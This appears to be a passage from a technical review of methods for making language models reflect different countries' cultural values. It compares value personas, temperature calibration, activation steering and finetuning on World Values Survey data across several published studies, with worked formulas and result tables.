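The researchers compared this method with three simpler prompts, using twelve models and ten countries. Most of the countries were at the edges of the map. The table gives the average gap between the models' mean answers and the population's, as a fraction of each question's scale.

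| Population | "Typical human" | Country persona | Demographic persona | Value persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Iceland | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.097 |
| Sweden | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Taiwan | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
| Ghana | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.121 |
| Jordan | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| All ten | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.108 |

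Again, naming the country improved results for Jordan and Ghana and worsened them for the Nordic countries, this time with models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Exaggeration can't be the only cause, because when Abels and colleagues placed one model's country personas on the map, the personas consistently stopped short of the countries they represented. Value personas had the smallest average error for all ten countries. They also reduced the difference in error between Jordan and the United Kingdom from 0.089 with no country named to 0.039.

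But the comparison is uneven because a value persona contains ten real answers from someone in the target population, and some of the 35 test questions are closely related to those ten. A model given a person's answer about the importance of God can easily predict whether that person is religious. So the result shows that models can predict some opinions from others, but it is much weaker evidence of their knowledge about Jordan. Adding the nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference.

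Value personas require data from the target population, while a country label does not, so a fair comparison for value personas is finetuning on survey answers, which also requires such data. Value personas take more compute to run because each one needs its own query, but most of the improvement came from the first few personas sampled.

Greco and colleagues' 93,312 generated personas, from January 2026, show roughly how much of the map such descriptions can reach. Their positions form an oval centred slightly toward the secular end. It slopes downward from left to right because happy, trusting personas tend to fall at the lower right, where people are traditional but self-expressive, and unhappy, distrustful ones at the upper left. Among countries, by contrast, those that are more self-expressive tend to be more secular.

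Greco and colleagues used every possible combination of values once, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. The oval therefore shows only what the model can express, and the slope doesn't mean that the model misunderstands people. The range is wide enough to suggest that the model can give the right answers, and that country personas miss their targets because the label brings out the wrong ones. Two other models produced a similar overall spread, though the exact positions differed.

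### Restoring the spread of answers

Even with value personas, the models' answers varied much less than people's. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, *T*, which changes the probability *p* of each answer *k* to:

p̃(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely answers more likely, but on an ordered scale it also tends to pull the average toward the middle. Abels and colleagues correct for this with a second factor:

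q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) · exp(β · r(k))

Here r(k) is the answer's number on the scale. A positive β favours high answers and a negative β favours low ones. The researchers choose the β that restores the original average. The table shows an invented example with four possible answers and a temperature of 2.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 9% | 81% | 9% | 2.98 |
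| Higher temperature only | 6% | 19% | 56% | 19% | 2.88 |
| With the correction (β ≈ 0.18) | 4% | 16% | 57% | 23% | 2.98 |

Abels and colleagues used the human answers to all the other questions to find the right temperature for each question. The calibrated answers were about as varied as people's, and the error in the averages stayed the same by design. The method adjusts one question at a time, so it isn't designed to restore the links between a person's answers to different questions. Libovický found that these links were wrong in a model whose averages were nearly right.

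Lowering the temperature increased the average error for every type of prompt. This is a reason to distrust map positions measured at temperature 0, including those of Tao and colleagues' country personas.

### Steering with scenarios

Activation steering changes the model's internal state and can leave the prompt unchanged. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. If researchers can find the change in these numbers that corresponds to a more secular answer, they can add that change to the activations while the model runs.

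*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (June 2026) does this with everyday dilemmas based on the ten map questions. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote candidate dilemmas, and the researchers selected 600 about family, work and the law. They used half to find the steering directions and the other half to test those directions.

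To find a direction, they give the model the same situation twice, once followed by the secular choice and once by the traditional one. They record the activations at a given layer each time and subtract the second set from the first. Averaging the differences over many scenarios cancels out much of what is peculiar to holidays or any other single topic. The result is the steering vector, **v**. At test time they add a multiple of it to the model's activations, **h**:

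**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) after secular choices and (1, 2) after traditional ones. The vector would be the difference, (2, −1), and steering with α = 0.5 would add 1 to the first activation and subtract 0.5 from the second. A negative α pushes the model toward traditional values. The vector contains no information about any country. To target a country, the researchers choose the α that brings the model closest to that country's position on the map, so this method also needs survey data.

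The effect was measured from the probabilities the model assigned to the two choices, labelled A and B in random order. This avoids some problems with direct questions. When given a detailed description of a national persona, Llama 3.2 3B refused 30% of the survey questions, and 40% of Qwen3 4B's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10. In the scenarios, both models and Google's Gemma 3 4B looked more secular and self-expressive than they had in the survey.

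To place a model on the map, the researchers rescale its probability of choosing an option in a scenario to fit the original survey scale. A 90% chance of supporting elective holidays therefore counts as a strongly secular answer about God, even though a high probability can reflect a mild preference. There is also only partial evidence that the scenarios measure the same values as the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their choices were significantly related to their survey answers for six of the ten questions.

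The researchers steered the three models toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They also tried prompts that either named the country or described a person with its average survey answers. Describing a person worked better than naming the country, especially for Vietnam and India. Combining the description with steering brought each model closer to the four countries, on average, than either method did alone. Llama barely moved under any method, while Gemma moved easily. When steering, raising α above about 0.6 had no further effect on the models' positions.

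Steering made the models slightly worse at other tasks. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, steering and prompting together lowered Gemma's accuracy from 60.8% to as low as 53.0%, although the detailed prompt alone reduced it to 56.2%. Qwen lost about three percentage points and Llama about two.

### Why both axes move

Steering a model along one axis of the map also moved it along the other. The entanglement ratio measures this effect by dividing the movement along the unintended axis by the movement along the intended one. A ratio of 0 means the model moved only along the intended axis, and a ratio of 1 means it moved equally along both.

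| Model | Steering alone | Steering and a detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Steering Qwen one unit toward self-expression also moves it about 0.8 units along the traditional-secular axis. The models' paths nearly overlapped whether they were steered along one axis or the other.

The likely reason is that the values on the two axes often appear together in people's writing. The map puts homosexuality on the horizontal axis and abortion on the vertical one, but writers who accept one often accept the other. A vector made from scenarios about homosexuality would then capture some of the general difference between liberal and conservative writing, so adding it would also affect answers about abortion.

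The researchers note that the axes are also correlated in the human data, at 0.474 across countries, so a country one standard deviation more self-expressive than average tends to be about half a standard deviation more secular. If countries are spread about equally along both axes, the models' ratios of 0.72 to 0.81 suggest that steering links the two axes more strongly than they are linked among real countries.

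Whether this unintended movement helps depends on the target country. A model that starts at the upper right has to become both more traditional and less self-expressive to resemble Jordan, so the movement helps. It gets in the way for countries such as the United States, which is self-expressive but fairly traditional, and Russia, which is fairly secular but less self-expressive. Greco and colleagues' personas reached those corners of the map, though with other models. This suggests that a detailed description of someone's values can move a model along each axis independently, which a single steering vector can't do.

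## Finetuning on survey answers

Unlike prompts and steering vectors, finetuning changes a model's weights. Most researchers who finetune on values still name a country or culture in the prompt, during training and afterwards, so a fair test compares the finetuned model with the original model given the same prompt.

Three of the five main studies compare their models' answers with survey answers, each using a different score. The other two use other tests, such as detecting hate speech. None of the five places its models on the cultural map. Because the measures differ, gains of the same number of points in two studies aren't equivalent.

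### From a survey row to a training example

The WVS data file has a row for each respondent, with columns for their country, sex, age and answer to every question. To train a model on individual answers, researchers turn each answer into a short training example. The prompt contains a description of the respondent and the question, and the target is the option the respondent chose. To train on a country's combined answers instead, they count how many of its respondents chose each option.

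Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. One of their prompts asks how someone from Andorra would answer a question about interest in politics, lists four options labelled A to D, and ends with "my answer would be (", so the model only has to supply the next letter. In the survey, 15% of Andorrans were very interested in politics, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all.

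During training, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The usual measure of its error is the cross-entropy loss, −log(p), where p is the probability it gave the target token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The loss for a longer answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights to lower it, and repeats this over thousands of examples.

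This loss ignores the order of the options. Suppose a Chinese respondent chose 1 on the God question, and the model gives that answer a probability of 50%. The loss is 0.69 whether the model puts the other 50% on 2 or on 10.

### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are tables of weights. Each matrix W turns a list of activations, x, into a new list, Wx. Full finetuning can change every number in W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

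W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number the researchers choose in advance, and α is a constant that controls the size of the change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, initially sets B to zero, so the model starts out giving the same answers as before.

Full finetuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with about 8 billion parameters, would train 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, which Cao and colleagues used, B and A have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 in total, which is 0.4% as many. LoRA can make only fairly simple changes, because every row of BA is a combination of the same eight rows of A. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model to a new task needs only such changes, and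 in their tests on GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough.

Like activation steering, LoRA adds a term to the original output, so Wx becomes Wx + (α/r) · BAx. A steering vector is the same for every text, but LoRA's term depends on x, so it can differ between a prompt about Egypt and one about Finland.

After training, developers can either add BA to W permanently, which leaves the model as fast as before, or store the small matrices separately. For GPT-3, these matrices took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model itself. Developers could therefore keep a separate set for each country in little storage space, if separate training turned out to work better than training on all countries together.

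### Three training targets

Researchers can train a model on a group's most common answer, on answers sampled from individuals, or on the full distribution of answers. Suppose 60% of people in a country agree with a statement and 40% disagree, and let p be the model's probability of answering "agree".

| Target | Average loss | Value of p with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | −log(p) | 1 |
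| Sampled individual answers | −0.6 · log(p) − 0.4 · log(1 − p) | 0.6 |
| Full distribution | 0.6 · log(0.6/p) + 0.4 · log(0.4/(1 − p)) | 0.6 |

With the first target, every training example for this question has the answer "agree", so raising the probability of "agree" always reduces the loss. If training goes on long enough, the model stops answering "disagree", even though 40% of respondents did. With individual answers, the average loss is 0.67 when the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6, but it rises to 0.98 at 0.9, because the model then gives a probability of only 0.1 to the answer that 40% of respondents chose.

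The third formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's answers and the model's. It equals the second formula minus a constant, so the same value of p minimises both. Using the full distribution has the practical advantage that a single training example reflects the answers of a thousand or more people, whereas a sample of ten could easily split seven to three or five to five by chance.

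Training on the most common answer can also exaggerate differences between countries. On the God question, the most common answer is 1 in China and 10 in the United States. If a model learned these answers perfectly, its Chinese and American personas would answer nine points apart, although the real averages differ by only 3.9.

The choice of target matters less when researchers test at temperature 0, because even a model that has learned the 60/40 split exactly will always answer "agree".

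The best evidence on training targets comes from *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared several training methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Its score is 100 × (1 − normalised Wasserstein distance), so 100 is a perfect match. Before training, the model scored 81.25 when answering as people described by their country and one other trait. Training on only the most common answer lowered this to 80.30. The same training slightly raised Qwen3-8B's average score, from 78.74 to 79.37.

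Luo and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model gives an answer and receives a reward. With one algorithm, PPO, the reward was the share of people who gave that answer. In the 60/40 example, the average reward would be 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when the model always agrees. The score fell to 80.42. With another algorithm, GRPO, the reward was lower for answers that the model gave more often than people did, and the score rose to 83.85. The algorithms also differ in other ways, but these results are what we would expect if unanimity were the problem.

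### Matching the distribution at the first token

To train on full distributions, Cao and colleagues look only at the first token of the answer, which is the option's letter. The model gives each letter a raw score, z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Training then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the survey percentages. The researchers trained seven models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 150 questions in 46 countries. They tested the models on 17 other countries and on new questions about politics. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the middle column, the prompt named a random country instead of the right one.

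| Test | Original model | Finetuned, random country | Finetuned, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Same questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| New questions, same countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
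| Average | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

Finetuning gained 0.210 over the original model when both models' prompts named the right country. But 0.173 of that gain remained when the prompt named a random country, so the model had mostly learned how people in general spread their answers over the options. The original model was bad at this, so the improvement is real, but it isn't knowledge of specific countries such as Egypt or Peru. On new questions, naming the right country added only 0.02 to 0.03.

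The order of the options mattered about as much as the country. Shuffling the options lowered the average score from 0.823 to 0.782, slightly below the score with a random country.

It's also unclear how much better the model is than a simple average of the training countries' answers. Cao and colleagues report that this average scores 0.509 for the African countries on the same questions, which is hard to reconcile with the finetuned model's score of 0.826 when it wasn't told which country to answer for.

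The training also raised Llama 3's score on questions from a different survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, from 0.617 to 0.767 in ten countries from the training set and from 0.613 to 0.755 in the medium-GDP countries.

After finetuning, all seven models had average scores between 0.801 and 0.826, with no clear advantage for larger ones. Of the three sizes of a distilled Qwen model, the 14-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher than the 32-billion one. Scores before finetuning varied much more. Llama 3's base version rose from 0.765 to 0.812, while the instruction-tuned version started far lower and finished higher. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, reprint these figures and conclude that specialised training helps base models more, but Llama 3's instruction-tuned version gained more than its base version.

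Two other losses gave worse results. A cross-entropy version averaged 0.778, presumably because its target was a single answer, since cross-entropy against the full distribution would amount to the same training as the original loss. A loss based on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options, averaged 0.756.

Even after training, the models' answers differed less from country to country than real people's do. Cao and colleagues warn that their models are specialised tools for predicting survey results, and didn't test whether the training changes what a model says in ordinary conversation.

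### Generated questions and answers

Earlier methods used much less survey data and supplemented it with text generated by language models. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) started with only 50 WVS questions and the answers of nine cultures, defined by language. For Arabic culture, for example, the target was the average of the answers from Jordan and Iraq. An average can misrepresent a divided population as badly as the most common answer does.

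The researchers used GPT-4 to reword the questions and kept the answers the same, which added about 500 examples per culture. A filter removed rewordings that changed the meaning too much, but it missed some. For example, a question about making one's parents proud became one about bringing them "vanity". The researchers then finetuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, which cost about $6 per culture.

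The tests covered 59 datasets in the nine languages, and most required the models to judge whether a text was offensive, hateful, biased or spam. These tests were new to the models, but the cultures were the same as in training. The finetuned models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average, and 7.9% higher than GPT-3.5 when its prompt included relevant Wikipedia text. A version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters gained only 2.2%. There was no obvious improvement for Korean. Performance fell on every task with 1,000 generated examples instead of 500.

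These results don't show that the models' values moved closer to anyone's. GPT-3.5 often replied that it couldn't judge a sentence without context, while the finetuned models usually gave a definite answer. That change alone could raise the score on a test that requires a yes or a no.

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, used no human answers for training. Their method, CultureSPA, assumes that a model already contains a good deal of knowledge about other cultures but doesn't use it reliably. They had Llama 3 8B generate roughly 13,000 new questions, using 260 WVS questions as examples. The model answered each one first without a country in the prompt and then as a person from each of 18 countries. Whenever naming a country changed the answer, the researchers kept the new answer as a training target. This gave them 62,127 examples.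 In a second version, they also prompted the model to consider how the country's culture relates to others.

Their score is 100 if the model picks the most common answer to every question. A model that reproduced a 60/40 split would therefore lose points each time it gave the minority's answer. Without a country in the prompt, Llama 3 scored 62.29. The table gives its scores with three kinds of prompt.

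| Prompt | Original model | CultureSPA | CultureSPA, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 66.22 | 67.29 | 68.01 |
| Country and comparison with other cultures | 67.50 | 67.77 | 67.65 |
| The same, plus five real survey answers | 67.66 | 69.11 | 68.96 |

Naming the country raised the score by 3.93 points, and the better version of CultureSPA added another 1.79. But the original model reached 67.50, only about half a point below the trained model, when the prompt asked for a comparison with other cultures. Training helped more when the prompt also contained survey answers. With the country prompt, training raised Mistral-7B's score from 61.7 to 65.8, a larger gain than Llama 3's.

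Xu and colleagues tested the models on the same 260 questions that had served as examples, and on the same 18 countries. This overlap is only a limited concern, because the training data contained no survey answers, and the score was almost the same (67.28) when they used only one example question from each of thirteen topics.

The more serious limitation is that the model learns only from its own beliefs about each country. If it has a stereotyped idea of Kenyans, training could reinforce the stereotype. The researchers argue that answers that change with the country are more accurate than those that don't. They show that training on the unchanged answers made the model worse at representing Asian and African countries. This supports their way of choosing examples, but it doesn't rule out stereotypes among the examples they kept.

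The two studies had conflicting results on whether to train a separate model for each culture. In CultureLLM, separate models gained about twice as much as a single model for all nine cultures. In CultureSPA, a joint model did slightly better than separate ones (67.29 against 66.75), except with only a fifth of the data. The studies measured different things, so neither result settles the question.

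### Personas of varying detail

A model may represent Germans fairly well and still be wrong about married German men in the countryside. Luo and colleagues designed ACE-Align to address this problem. Each of their personas combines a country with up to four traits: sex, education, marital status, and urban or rural residence.

The method trains the model on how answers change when one trait changes. Suppose 70% of married, urban women with a degree in some country accept divorce, compared with 50% of those without one. The difference is 20 percentage points. If the model's figures are 90% and 85%, its difference is only 5 points, and training tries to close the 15-point gap between the two differences. For a question with K ordered options, the loss is:

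d = (1/K) · Σ |ΔF_model(k) − ΔF_human(k)|

F(k) is the share of answers at option k or lower, and ΔF(k) is how much that share changes with the trait. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss accounts for the order of the options. ACE stands for "attribute causal effect", but the survey shows only that people with degrees answer differently, not that getting a degree changes people's views.

A model could get every difference between groups right and still get the levels wrong, for example by answering 90% and 70% instead of 70% and 50%. ACE-Align therefore trains first on each group's most common answer and then on the differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first step alone makes the results worse, but the two steps together work better than training on the differences alone. The table compares the methods on that model.

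| Method | Country and one trait | Country and four traits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.25 | 80.60 |
| Original model, more elaborate prompt | 81.64 | 80.76 |
| CultureSPA | 81.61 | 80.59 |
| Differences only | 82.68 | 82.36 |
| First-token training | 84.49 | 83.79 |
| ACE-Align | 85.87 | 85.42 |

Training on survey data clearly beat prompting here, while CultureSPA, which uses no survey data, did no better than the elaborate prompt. ACE-Align's lead of 1.4 to 1.6 points over Cao and colleagues' first-token training is much less certain. It wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level after correction for the number of comparisons, and first-token training was about four points better for Ethiopia. Even ACE-Align's best score here leaves an average distance of 14% of the scale, or about 1.3 points on the God question.

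The test questions mostly came from another survey, the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), but all fourteen countries were also in the training data. The ISSP data didn't cover Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, so for these countries the researchers held back a fifth of the WVS data instead. They later did the same for the other eleven countries. With one trait, those eleven gained an average of 8.7 points on the WVS and 3.7 on the ISSP, much of the difference being due to the original model's higher ISSP scores. The final scores were similar, at 87.6 on the WVS and 86.7 on the ISSP, so the model hadn't just memorised the WVS questions.

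Model size made more difference than in Cao and colleagues' study. Llama 3.1 70B started from almost the same score as the 8B version, but with one trait it gained 5.8 points instead of 4.6. The larger model gained only 0.2 points for Japan but at least 4.5 for every other country. Qwen3-8B gained 5.2 points with one trait and 4.1 with four.

### From a survey to news stories in Sri Lanka

The WVS provides little data for researchers who want a model to discuss one country's values in its own language. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) ran their own online survey of 205 Sri Lankans in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed. The respondents were volunteers and included few people from some ethnic and religious groups, so the list may not represent the country well. The majority rule also removes any value that only a minority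 holds, however important it is to them.

GPT-5-Mini turned Sri Lankan news articles into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports one of the 40 values, and Google Translate translated them into Sinhala. The researchers finetuned three models on most of these examples, mixed with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala. The training data didn't include the survey answers.

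They then tested the models on 1,000 new items in each language. Each item presents two statements, and the model has to decide whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after finetuning, and the share of answers in an unusable format.

| Model and method | English | Sinhala | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, full finetuning | 0.729 → 0.925 | 0.491 → 0.801 | 18.2% → 0% |
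| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 0.729 → 0.739 | 0.491 → 0.841 | 18.2% → 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 0.726 → 0.736 | 0.563 → 0.735 | 13.8% → 1.2% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 0.813 → 0.730 | 0.655 → 0.408 | 0.1% → 0.1% |

Some of the improvement has little to do with values. If the scoring counted unusable answers as wrong, the 9B model got about 75% of its usable answers right both before and after training. With LoRA, both Qwen models improved almost entirely in Sinhala, which the general Sinhala instructions could explain. Full finetuning of the 4B model is better evidence that the value examples helped, because its English score rose by 0.196, more than the unusable answers probably explain. To isolate the effect of the value examples, the researchers would need to train another copy on the Sinhala instructions alone.

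Aya-Expanse got much worse at the test, although it was the best of the finetuned models at explaining Sri Lankan values in English. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that it needed different training settings, and that learning to explain a value doesn't necessarily help a model choose between fixed options.

The study didn't compare finetuning with detailed cultural prompts, but mentioning Sri Lanka in the instructions made little difference. Choosing a larger model mattered more. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.953 across the two languages without this finetuning, compared with 0.863 for the best finetuned model.

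Situations from the news may still teach a model things that survey answers can't. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on WVS answers alone can make a model portray different cultures as too similar and interfere with its factual knowledge.

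## Finetuning on stories, conversations and norms

Survey answers are limited training material. Jordanian and Korean survey data contain the same questions, often with the same answers. A model finetuned on either may learn to fill in the questionnaire without changing how it writes or what it classifies as offensive.

Questionnaires are a limited guide to people's values, too. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave value questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and also asked them which values should come first in concrete situations, such as family matters. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) points out that questionnaires may miss a cultural perspective that appears in a model's other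 writing.

### Adding stories to survey answers

*From Surveys to Narratives* compares survey answers with two richer kinds of text. The researchers started with CultureLLM's reworded WVS questions and added either Wikipedia pages about each culture or examples from NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories that illustrate them. In one story, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting and asks whether she should leave by a certain time. The model learns whether this is acceptable in Britain.

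They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures and tested the adapters on CultureLLM's 59 datasets, which contain 68,607 texts. The main task is again to spot offensive texts. The table gives F1 scores for three instruction-tuned models. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are offensive with the share of offensive texts that the model flags, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
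|---|---|---|---|
| None, country named in prompt | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| Survey | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| NormAd | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Survey and NormAd | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Adding NormAd to the survey answers raised Llama's score by 11 points. But no mixture raised Gemma or Qwen above the score they already had with a prompt that named the country. The researchers didn't ask the survey questions again after training, so we don't know whether any of these adapters moved closer to a population's values.

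Survey training taught the models to follow instructions. Llama's share of unusable replies fell from 21% to 11%, and Gemma and Qwen stopped giving any. Since none of the three scores rose, the models seem to have learned the format of an answer without learning to judge better.

The same effect complicates the finding that survey data interferes with factual knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama scored 45.4 before training, 42.8 after training on survey data and 50.4 after training on both survey data and NormAd. With NormAd alone it scored only 19.6, but 72% of its replies were unusable. It had probably lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which the survey examples would have preserved.

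To check whether the cultures stay distinct, the researchers ran every adapter on every culture's tests. Their measure, C-DIST, is:

C-DIST = (1/n) · Σ M(i, i) / max M(j, i)

M(j, i) is the score of culture j's adapter on culture i's tests, and the maximum is over all n adapters. If every adapter is the best one for its own culture, C-DIST is 1. Its weakness is that ten identical adapters would also score 1, because they would all tie for best.

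For Llama, C-DIST rose from 0.76 with survey data to 0.89 with survey data and NormAd. The published scores for each pair of cultures make this less impressive, because most of the increase came from adapters doing better on tests in general. An average adapter went from 72% to 81% of the best score on *other* cultures' tests, while matching adapters went from 76% to 89%, so their advantage doubled from about 4 points to 8. With survey data alone, the Spanish adapter was the best on eight of the ten cultures' tests, including the Arabic and German ones. After the researchers added NormAd, it was the only adapter that was the best on its own culture's tests.

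The researchers also plotted the training texts by similarity of meaning. Survey examples from most cultures overlapped, and only the Arabic and Chinese ones stood clearly apart. But the Wikipedia and NormAd texts overlapped too, so overlap doesn't explain why NormAd worked better for Llama.

The comparison with Wikipedia isn't fair. The NormAd text was about four and a half times as long in total, and three of the Wikipedia pages described a different country from the one in the survey data: England instead of the United States, Portugal instead of Brazil, and Spain instead of Argentina and Mexico.

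A single Llama adapter trained on all ten cultures' survey answers scored 34.6, compared with 28.0 for separate adapters. This supports CultureSPA's result on joint training rather than CultureLLM's, although CultureLLM used much the same tests.

### Role-played conversations

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) instead trained models on social behaviour and tested them on the survey. Their method, CLCA, draws on theories that children learn a culture by imitating people and working out what those people intend.

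GPT-4 adapts social scenarios to a country, for instance by moving a meeting from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Each scenario has two characters with private goals. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B play the characters. GPT-4 then discards poor conversations, leaving 509 across Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. A model writes the intention behind each turn and whether it reflects a cultural expectation. The smaller models learn to generate each character's turns and the intentions behind them.

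For the test, the models took on 1,000 demographic personas per country and answered 44 WVS questions about social values as each one. The table gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the survey, where 0 is a perfect match, and the share of answers that matched those of the real respondent each persona was based on.

| Model | Divergence before | After | Matching answers before | After |
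|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.511 | 31.6% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.608 | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.593 | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 | 0.488 | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 | 32.7% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.608 | 0.603 | 32.7% | 33.7% |

Six of the seven models improved, some only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, but after training it was still further from the survey than Qwen2.5 7B had been at the start. The training conversations were in English, but the average divergence fell for all six Llama and Qwen models when the researchers asked the questions in Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish.

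The study's best feature is its controls. Replacing the dialogue with maths problems, while keeping the characters and settings, reduced Llama 3.1 8B's divergence only to between 0.58 and 0.59. Conversations based on Wikipedia pages about the five cultures left it at 0.601, and role-played conversations about cultural facts, such as what Kung Pao chicken is, raised it to 0.613. So neither the extra training nor knowledge of a country's food and festivals explains the gain. Both parts of the method mattered, since the divergence was 0.570 with dialogue alone, 0.604 with intentions alone and 0.511 with both.

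It's less clear that the conversations contain real cultural behaviour. In one, a Chinese security guard offers to escort a tourist to the restroom. The model labels this as the customary Chinese respect for elders, though the tourist is only 45 and the guard is 35. The role-play prompts also included information from the Inglehart-Welzel map, so the models may have partly learned a summary of the survey later used to test them.

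Liu and colleagues tested only survey answers, so CLCA has the opposite gap to *From Surveys to Narratives*. It is unknown whether the trained models would give a Mexican user different advice.

### Text not chosen for its values

Finetuning on the maths problems changed Llama's survey answers slightly, even though the problems have nothing to do with values. An older experiment found much larger side effects. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, finetuned mT5-small, a Google model with 0.3 billion parameters, on sentences from English news articles and from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian. Before and after training, the model filled in the blanks in 237 statements based on the WVS, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work", in thirteen languages.

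Finetuning on 2,000 sentences of news or Wikipedia changed between 7% and 35% of the answers, depending on the languages. Finetuning on religious texts changed 9% to 43%. The New Yorker and Fox News had less effect than Reuters, which the researchers had included as the neutral source.

The changes often went in the wrong direction. After training on either religious text, the model's German answers correlated better with German survey results, but its Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese answers correlated worse with results from Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, respectively.

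Choenni and colleagues then estimated which training sentences caused each change. When training in two languages changed the same answer, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. They conclude that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause of the changes. The scoring method could also exaggerate the changes, because it records only which of two options the model finds more likely. A model close to fifty-fifty on a statement could switch after almost any training.

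The result matters because most post-training data isn't about culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from public datasets. The model labeled 65% of a multilingual pretraining dataset as having cultural content, compared with 12% of an instruction dataset and under 1% of a reasoning dataset. These figures are rough, because the labels often disagreed with human ones and covered only the prompts in post-training data. If chatbots behave at all like mT5, even the 88% of the instruction data labeled as having no cultural content could shift their values.

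### Whose preferences, and in which language

Developers often translate English preference data to train models in other languages. *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (Jinnai, 2024) separates the effect of language from the effect of who supplied the judgements. Jinnai took two sets of short moral judgements, one from Japan and one from the United States, Canada and Britain, and translated each into the other's language. He then trained three Japanese models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. The table shows their accuracy on the Japanese test.

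| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese judgements, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese judgements, in English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
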